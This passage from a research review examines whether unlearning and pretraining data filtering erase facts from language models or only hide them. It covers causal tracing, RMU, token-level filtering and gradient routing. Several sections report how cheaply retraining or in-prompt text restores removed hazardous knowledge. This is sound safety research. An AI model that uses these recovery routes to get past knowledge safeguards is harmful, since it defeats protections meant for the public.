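while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 99.6% on the same measure, so this success alone does not prove that ROME had found where the facts were.

### Recall at the subject and read-out at the end

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) traced how a model gets from a subject's name to a predicted fact. The study used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. It blocked the last position from drawing on certain earlier tokens over several adjacent layers. Blocking the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the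 prompt, such as "grew up in", lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to pick up what the prompt is asking before it draws the answer from the subject.

By that point, the activations at the subject's last token hold far more than the one answer. Geva and colleagues converted them into words with the same step that the model uses for its final prediction. For "Iron Man", the top-ranked words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This makes sense because the model reads from left to right, and when it processes "Varnholt", it has no access to the rest of the sentence, which could be about her home town, her birth date or her books.

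The related words came mostly from the early MLPs. Switching these MLPs off for ten layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. Attention then selected the answer. For 68.2% of the prompts, the right answer was the top word in at least one attention layer's update to the last position. The answer had ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's activations, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked word.

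In about 30% of these cases in GPT-2, an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) also held the link between subject and answer in its own weights. Some heads held hundreds of such links. A fact is therefore spread over several parts of the network, each of which helps store many facts.

Translating activations into words is approximate, especially in the early layers. The account also covers only short facts about a named subject. Instructions for taking a medicine may have no single token where the model could gather all the necessary information.

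### What suppressing the answer can leave in place

If this account is right, there are several ways to make "Bergen" unlikely. A simple formula shows the difference between them:

score of "Bergen" = r × v + b

Here v is how strongly the model recalls the town at "Varnholt", r is how strongly it reads the town out for the question, and b is what other parts of the network add or subtract. Suppose v is 6, r is 1 and b is 0 before unlearning, so the score is 6. The table shows three ways to reduce the score to 0. The last column gives the score for a second question that has its own read-out of the same strength and does not trigger the subtraction.

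| Change | Score on the forget-set question | Score on the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken recall at the name (v = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Weaken the question's read-out (r = 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Add an opposing signal (b = −6) | 0 | 6 |

Only weakening recall erases the fact. Weakening the read-out or adding an opposing signal hides it, but the forget loss is the same for all three changes because it depends only on the probability of "Bergen". A retain loss discourages weakening the read-out, since the network also uses it to produce other people's home towns, but does not prevent an opposing signal that appears only with Ilse Varnholt's name.

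Selecting better tokens does not determine whether unlearning removes the model's recall of a fact or only suppresses the answer. A method could correctly pick "Bergen" and suppress it, yet leave the recall at "Varnholt" intact. This would explain why a model sometimes fails a direct question but still answers one about the country Varnholt grew up in.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact and then used ROME to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers. An edit's score was the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved:

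score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Tracing located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit, but edits in that range still succeeded. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

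ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little with other editing methods, where the choice of layer explained less of the variation. They also tested other tasks, including erasing a fact by minimising the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. Across all tasks and methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

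Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because every layer in the grid formula adds to the same running total. Causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but not where changing the weights would alter the answer most effectively.

These results are good evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for editing. They are weaker evidence that location does not matter for erasing a fact, because the scores measured only the model's answers. An edit that outweighed the old fact without removing it could still get a perfect score.

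### Unlearning in selected parts of the network

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter, but that causal tracing identifies the wrong components. It ranks components by their effect on the output, which favours those that read a fact out. They instead tried to find the layers that look the fact up. Their main dataset covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, the network was presumably adding the sport to its representation of the athlete.

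They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. One version changed only the MLPs in the lookup layers. Others changed components chosen by causal tracing, components chosen at random, or the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random versions had the same number of trainable parameters.

When Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions, the version with edited lookup layers gave the new answer with more than 40% higher accuracy than any other version. They also retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This brought back up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. In the models edited using causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport from the early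 layers, with a peak accuracy of almost 100%.

Every version used the same kind of loss on the same answer, the athlete's sport, so the differences in results came from the choice of weights. This is the best evidence that acting on the right token is not enough. The probe result is less independent than it looks, because Guo and colleagues used similar probes to choose the lookup layers. The retraining figures may also include lucky guesses, since there were only three sports. When Guo and colleagues made the models forget every athlete in one sport, the choice of components made little difference.

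In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They ran controlled experiments to test whether methods that restrict unlearning to selected regions of the weights work because of that selection. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), changing randomly chosen regions worked equally well, which suggests that forgetting does not require any fixed set of weights.

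The two studies may disagree partly because they set different goals. Lee and colleagues focus on the trade-off between forgetting and keeping other knowledge. Guo and colleagues found their clearest advantage when they changed the question format or retrained the model. There may be many parts of a network where an edit can stop it from stating a fact, but far fewer where an edit can remove the fact.

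### A model with facts in known weights

Both studies had to estimate where the facts were. Comparing two localization methods shows only whether they agree, and they could both be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance which weights would hold which facts. They continued training models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, and let text about a group change only that group's weights. Three groups served as the forget set and three as the retain set.

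After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues scored each weight by how it had changed. Their precision measure is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the forget-set groups scores higher than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO had the highest precision of the three existing methods, at only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better, even though they are designed to change only selected parts of the network. Yet SimNPO suppressed the forget-set answers almost as well as an "oracle", a simple gradient method that could change only the correct weights. A method can therefore make a model stop giving an answer without concentrating on the weights that store it, which fits Lee and colleagues' result.

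The oracle's precision of 0.915 follows from its design. The models' behaviour after further training matters more. Boglioni and colleagues briefly trained each model on other invented people's details, then asked it up to 200 times for the details it should have forgotten. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, followed by SimNPO, while the other two methods leaked many. But SimNPO, despite its low precision, resisted leaking phone numbers and driver's licences as well as the oracle did.

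Changing the right weights therefore seems to help, but it is not always necessary. It is also unclear how much of the oracle's advantage comes from location, because the comparison did not include the natural control, which is the same gradient method restricted to an equally large random set of weights. LACUNA also makes the task easier than in an ordinary model, because it keeps the forget set and the retain set in different weights.

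Overlap between the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept may be a harder problem in practice than locating a fact. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where a model stores a fact from how much structure the fact shares with retained knowledge, and finds that more sharing means more damage to what the model should keep. Knowing exactly which weights hold the instructions for a medicine would not help much if the same weights held the rest of pharmacology.

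The right weights to update may also change during training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns against relying on a fixed map of important components while training continues to alter the model. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about storage as only one input when choosing which weights to update, and considers whether that choice should change later. Treating location as one consideration among several, as these studies do, fits the mixed evidence better than searching for the one place where a fact is stored.

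### Traces inside unlearned models

Wang and colleagues instead looked for what remains after unlearning. They converted the activations at each layer of unlearned models into words and tracked the rank of the correct answer's first token. After gradient ascent, this token's rank rose quickly in the middle layers, both on TOFU and on questions about Harry Potter. But gradient ascent had removed little in their experiments, and the answer still ranked high in the final layers. The result therefore shows where a fact appears when unlearning has largely failed, and is weaker evidence about a model that has stopped giving the answer.

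Wang and colleagues' method, PERMU, does act on recall at the subject, because it adds noise mainly to the subject's name, as in the corrupted run of causal tracing. But its training target still concerns only the output, so training may not weaken the recall itself.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, examined the weights of two open models and identified "concept vectors", sets of parameters that encode a particular concept, for hundreds of concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which is strong evidence that the vectors mattered. This finding is harder to turn into an unlearning method. According to Guo and colleagues,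 an earlier version of the study tried to unlearn by targeting the MLPs that contain these traces, but this worked only when their locations were provided.

RMU seems to hide knowledge in a different way, by overwriting activations. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pushed a model's activations on hazardous text in various directions and measured accuracy on WMDP. In Zephyr, a random direction lowered accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a direction associated with truthfulness lowered it to 28.2%. The truthfulness direction also raised the model's score on a truthfulness test from 39.0% to 44.9%. Neither direction was chosen for its connection to biology or computer security, yet both lowered WMDP accuracy by nearly the same amount. A large push therefore probably blocks access to the knowledge instead of removing particular facts.

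### Neurons that hide a fact

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for hiding at the level of neurons, by which they mean single numbers in a layer's activations. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. If h is 2 and a small increase in h raises P at a rate of 0.1, the influence is 0.2, roughly the amount by which P would fall if the neuron were switched off. A negative influence means that the neuron holds the answer back.

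Erasing a fact should reduce the positive influences. Yang and colleagues applied five common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using facts about famous people from the FaithUn benchmark. In most cases, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. They call the neurons behind this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". After gradient ascent with a retain loss, positive influence fell only in the last layers. The new opposing neurons appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which earlier tokens a position draws on, as one would expect if unlearning had blocked the read-out of the fact but left its recall intact.

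Part of this growth could come from the measure itself, because ∂P/∂h is proportional to P(1 − P). If unlearning lowers P from 0.95 to 0.33, this factor rises from 0.05 to 0.22, so every influence, positive or negative, would be more than four times as large even if nothing else changed. That would make opposing neurons look stronger and hide some of the loss of positive influence. It might also help explain why Yang and colleagues found, to their surprise, that positive influences grew too.

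A second experiment supports their explanation better. They started with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, added a penalty on the growth of negative influence, and called the result SSIUU. Positive influence then fell across many layers, and much less negative influence appeared. When they retrained the models on a tenth of the forget set, accuracy on the remaining facts rose from zero to 48.1% without the penalty but only to 14.8% with it. The two versions share a basic loss, so the penalty probably made the difference. It is not the only way to get such a result, since NPO reached just 18.3% without it.

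Unlearning that hides a fact instead of removing it can also reveal the fact. Yang and colleagues converted the activations in layers 18 to 27 into words and checked whether the right answer was more probable than a random wrong one. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, it was more probable only about 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a model without the knowledge. Someone who picked the less probable answer would therefore be right about 80% of the time. SSIUU brought the rate close to 50%.

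### How far this applies to token-targeted methods

None of the existing methods tested in *LACUNA* or *Erase or Hide?* gives extra weight to the informative tokens of a forget text, nor do any of the 13 methods that Wang and colleagues compared with PERMU. It is therefore unknown whether methods such as SHRED and ATWU weaken recall at the subject's name or only suppress the answer.

The editing experiments come closest to token-level unlearning. When Hase and colleagues erased a fact, and when Guo and colleagues replaced an athlete's sport, the loss acted only on the answer, which is the token a perfect selector would choose for a short fact. Guo and colleagues still found large differences in how much of the fact survived, depending on which weights they changed. Deeb and Roger's experiment also suggests that selecting the right token isn't enough, since restricting the forget loss to the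 year of an event made no significant difference after retraining.

The form of the loss may matter more than which tokens are selected. SHRED's fixed targets give training an end point, whereas gradient ascent has none and may need strong opposing neurons to keep lowering the tokens' probability. Measuring neuron influences after both losses, with and without token selection, would test this. LACUNA's models would suit this test because both the weights that hold each email address and the tokens that spell it out are known.

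Even a good result there would apply only to facts that link one subject to one answer. Hase and colleagues caution that other forms of knowledge may behave differently. In the advice to take levothyroxine and calcium tablets four hours apart, the interval depends on both medicines, and a patient may name them in either order. The model might recall the interval when it reads the second name, or work it out only when it reaches the question. No one has traced hazardous procedures in this way, so it is unknown whether they have a point of recall that unlearning could target.

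## Filtering tokens before the model learns them

When token-targeted unlearning fails, it is hard to tell whether the method picked the wrong tokens or picked the right ones but left the fact in the weights. Filtering the training text helps separate these explanations. A token filter also has to pick tokens, but the model is never trained to predict them, so there is no stored fact to erase afterwards. If the model can still answer questions about the subject, the most likely reason is that the filter missed some of the text that covers it.

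Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the main experiment of this kind in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep models from learning it while still teaching them biology. Their definition of medicine follows the content of medical exams and includes symptoms, treatments, physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or childcare. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

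### Marking spans as well as keywords

A token filter needs a label for every token in the collection, far more than people could write. Rathi and Radford started from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Nearly all the numbers must be zero for any given token, which leads many of them to correspond to a recognisable subject, such as health or a particular drug.

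They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 entries, built for the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. One language model wrote a description of each entry and another picked out the descriptions that concerned medicine. After discarding unreliable descriptions, they had 600 medical entries. The labelling program then works in two steps:

1. It marks a token as medical if at least two of the 600 entries are far above their usual level, by four standard deviations or more.
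2. It marks a token next to a medical one if any of the 600 entries is above zero, and repeats this until no more tokens qualify.

The second step expands keywords into spans. In "insert the catheter", for example, it is meant to mark all three words, not just "catheter". In "take levothyroxine before breakfast", it may let the filter catch "before", which a list of rare words would miss.

Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole collection would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford labelled a sample and trained a much smaller classifier on 8.2 million of its tokens. The classifier combines two language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, because the words on both sides help to show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on the test set was 0.894, where

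F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of marked tokens that are medical, and recall is the share of medical tokens that the classifier marks. Both are measured against the autoencoder's labels, which also contain errors.

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and still misses medical phrases elsewhere. A document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but the autoencoder marked only half of the tokens in them as medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token. The medical tokens in the flagged documents amount to far more than a few rare words per document, although the labels only identify tokens about medicine and don't show which ones a model needs to learn it.

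### Ignoring the loss or hiding the token

Once the classifier has marked the tokens, the simpler option is to ignore the loss on them. If mᵢ is 1 for a marked token and 0 for any other, the training loss becomes

−Σ (1 − mᵢ) log p(token i | all the tokens before it)

The model still reads the marked tokens as context for later ones. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "She has to take levothyroxine before breakfast, so she sets her alarm for six", and the filter marks the four words from "take" to "breakfast". The model isn't trained to predict those words, but it is trained to predict "alarm" after reading them, so it may learn to associate the medicine's name with mornings.

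The stricter option also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so "levothyroxine" never appears in the model's input. The missing words could make the rest of the text harder to learn from.

### What the filtered models knew

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their loss on medical research articles. They then estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. At the largest size, the model with hidden tokens had used over 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need, and the model with document filtering had used about 30 times as much. Both ratios grew with model size.

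The figure of 7,000 is probably less exact than it looks. The researchers increased training text in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would therefore train an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the main series. The estimate seems to depend on extrapolating the trend beyond those models.

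The filter also interferes directly with loss on medical text, so answers to questions are a fairer test. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They also wrote much worse answers to common health questions. In one place the paper says token filtering reduced correct answers tenfold, and in another up to twentyfold. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model with hidden tokens described a cold as "a lack of heat, usually below 10°C". It had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one, a result that a filter based on word frequency could not have produced.

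Scores on the multiple-choice tests fell slightly in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford also compared the two kinds of filter at many settings, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens from the training text of 521-million-parameter models. When both filters reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, the token filter consistently reduced performance in biology less.

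Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *DETER* with models of up to a billion parameters, and their results make the advantage look smaller. In their largest model, hiding tokens raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 3.04, compared with 1.27 for document filtering. But it also raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44. The ratio of medical to biological damage was about 3 for both filters, and the two ratios were also close in the smaller models. By this measure, the token filter was stronger but hardly more selective. However, these figures cover only one setting of each filter per model size, so the wider comparison by Rathi and Radford is better evidence on selectivity.

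### Retraining a filtered model

To test how well filtering resists an attacker who has the weights, Rathi and Radford trained each model further on medical articles from PubMed until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. Unlike in a relearning test on held-out facts, the training text contains the missing knowledge, so even a model that knew no medicine would improve. The document-filtered model is therefore a useful but imperfect substitute for a retrained reference model. If an unlearned model recovers with less text than the document-filtered model needs, it probably still had some medical knowledge.

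RMU failed this test. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model with hidden tokens, a third as many as the one that ignored the loss, and two-thirds as many as the document-filtered one. Its loss on medical text started about three times as high as that of the model with hidden tokens but fell steeply within a few steps, as one would expect if RMU had blocked access to knowledge that was still in the weights.

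The table shows the amount of text needed in both studies, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering.

| Safeguard | Rathi and Radford, 1.8 billion parameters | Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU on an unfiltered model | 0.7 | – |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | – | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss ignored | 2 | – |
| Token filtering, tokens hidden | 9 | 2.2 |
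| Document filtering with suppression during training | – | 20.4 |

Hiding the tokens was over four times as effective as ignoring their loss. A model evidently learns something useful from medical words in its input even when it is never trained to predict them. Token-targeted unlearning methods that act only on predictions may miss this kind of learning.

The advantage of token filtering was much smaller in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment. The reason is unclear because the studies differed in model size, training algorithm and the share of tokens they hid. Their largest token-filtered model, trained on about 20 billion tokens, then needed only about 230,000 tokens of PubMed text, roughly the length of two novels, to match the unfiltered model's loss. It may have matched that loss without learning all the missing medicine, because loss also falls as a model picks up the vocabulary and style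 of research papers.

Glarou and Jaggi's own method, in the last row, adds a step of gradient ascent on the discarded medical documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here ordinary training kept repairing the damage. They also tried suppressing only the tokens that a classifier picked as medical, instead of whole documents. In a model with 113 million parameters, this did less harm to biology but made medicine easier to relearn, reducing the multiple from 3.05 to between 2.43 and 2.94, depending on how they chose the tokens. They suspect that errors in the token labels may explain part of the difference.

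### Errors in the labels

Filtering is sensitive to classifier errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though further errors mattered progressively less. A developer can compensate by marking more tokens, including doubtful ones. This removes more medical knowledge, but the model also learns everything else more slowly, so it works best for developers who can afford a larger model.

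Imprecise labels can still be useful. Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers by giving every token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. This would help with hazardous knowledge, since an expert can judge a document far more easily than each of its words.

However, random errors may be less harmful than the errors a real filter would make. If a classifier consistently misses texts that explain a technique in plain language, the model could learn the technique from those texts.

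### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering a subject out of training stops a model from recognising questions about it. They trained chat versions of their largest models to refuse health questions but answer general requests. The model trained with hidden tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained by ignoring the loss on filtered tokens refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering worked badly because the resulting model refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

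Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it should do poorly at distinctions within medicine. Small filtered models were indeed substantially worse than an unfiltered one at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model refuses more selectively when it knows more about the hazardous subject. They mark hazardous sentences with a special token during further training, then teach the model to give the hazardous answer when the token is present and to refuse when it is absent. With a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 79.2% to 17.9%, while accuracy on a mix of biology, virology and general questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model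 only to refuse reduced the same two scores to 1.9% and 47.9%. When they varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct, models that retained more of the knowledge also refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Rathi and Radford's models had to separate medicine from everything else, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted a model to refuse hazardous questions about biology and still answer harmless ones about viruses. A model can refuse a whole subject without knowing anything about it, but it seems to need knowledge of the subject to refuse only part of it. Lee and colleagues' method is no use for models with published weights, because the model still has the knowledge.

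### Filtering whole documents at a larger scale

O'Brien and colleagues tested document filtering on larger models (6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens) and on knowledge closer to the real hazard. A language model first extracted key terms from WMDP's biology papers. The stronger of their two filters discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The milder filter passed such documents to a classifier for a second check during the final stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

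The filter uses rare words to identify a document's topic, which is what they are best for. It then removes the whole document, including the ordinary words that connect the rare ones.

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model can score well above chance (25%) without knowing any biology. They therefore also had the models rate each answer without seeing the other options. Filtered models scored at about chance on this version and showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

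The models also resisted relearning hazardous knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific papers. Training on Wikipedia text restored none of it, whereas the unlearned models in Łucki and colleagues' study recovered most of their hazardous knowledge after training on ten harmless texts. This is strong evidence that the filtered models did not contain the knowledge in suppressed form.

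An attacker can still put the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a paper's abstract in the prompt, filtered models could answer questions about it well. Filtering removes facts but not the ability to read and use them, so a model that had never read about levothyroxine could still tell a patient when to take it if the prompt included the leaflet. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts a trained model's activations on hazardous text, did prevent models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards held up when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

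Retraining is also cheap for anyone who has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing this filter would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien has argued separately that filtering alone is not enough to make open models safe.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

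Filters fail on hazardous text that nobody has labelled, because the model learns from it as from any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to limit this damage by deciding in advance where hazardous knowledge will go. Their method is a form of gradient routing, which controls which weights each piece of training text can change. They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

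- Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights.
- Some of the text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- The remaining text, which may include unwanted material that the labels missed, can change every weight.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the reserved weights to zero. The method works because the model also tends to use these weights on unlabelled text about the unwanted subject, so training on that text mostly changes them. They demonstrated this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, the labels missed 144 million Spanish tokens. After removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the number missed. The share that leaked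 into the other weights fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed biology. At the same performance on other subjects, their method removed more biology than filtering out the biology articles alone, or filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science too. It required the equivalent of about 5% more compute. Undoing the removal took 350 steps of retraining, the same as for the stricter filter, versus 50 for RMU.

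Shilov and colleagues also found that a wide range of tokens in biology articles became moderately harder to predict, not just a few extreme ones. If a handful of rare words carried the knowledge, we would expect the increase in loss to be concentrated on those words. But the measurement covers all biology text, so it can't show how many tokens carry any particular fact.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once, with a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run replaced five separately filtered models, and the resulting model resisted retraining about as well as they did. In tests on models with up to 5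 billion parameters, the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size, and the modular models closely matched the filtered ones. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, cautions that it has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any version of Claude.

### Scale, proxies and missed tokens

All these models are small by current standards. The trends with size are encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that they could reverse if very capable models learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. A stronger effect also may not last. Maiwald and colleagues filtered virus proteins out of the training data for models that process protein sequences. Both the effect and the cost of reversing it grew as the models went from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but reversing it in the largest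 model still cost only about $80.

Medicine may also be easier to filter than hazardous knowledge, because it is a broad subject with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas dangerous biology is a narrow part of a field that developers want to keep. In one of the few published tests on real hazards, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, with no loss of useful abilities. That is a much weaker result than the near-chance scores on medical exams. Anthropic also suggests that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

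Retraining is a more practical obstacle. The classifier takes little compute, but filtering cannot repair an existing model, so a developer who discovers a gap in the filter may have to train again from the beginning. Starting late also weakens the filter, which was about ten times less effective in Rathi and Radford's tests when the first 40% of training was unfiltered.

The most basic objection is that the classifier marks tokens about medicine, while a developer wants to remove the tokens that make a model better at medicine, and these may differ. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates suggested that a text can shape an answer without sharing its vocabulary. A page on how to schedule any two things that must stay four hours apart contains no medical words, but it could help a model advise a patient who takes levothyroxine and calcium. Span labelling cannot catch this page because it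 has no medical keyword from which to grow a span. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering by influence instead, which would mean estimating how each piece of text affects the unwanted skill before deciding what to remove.
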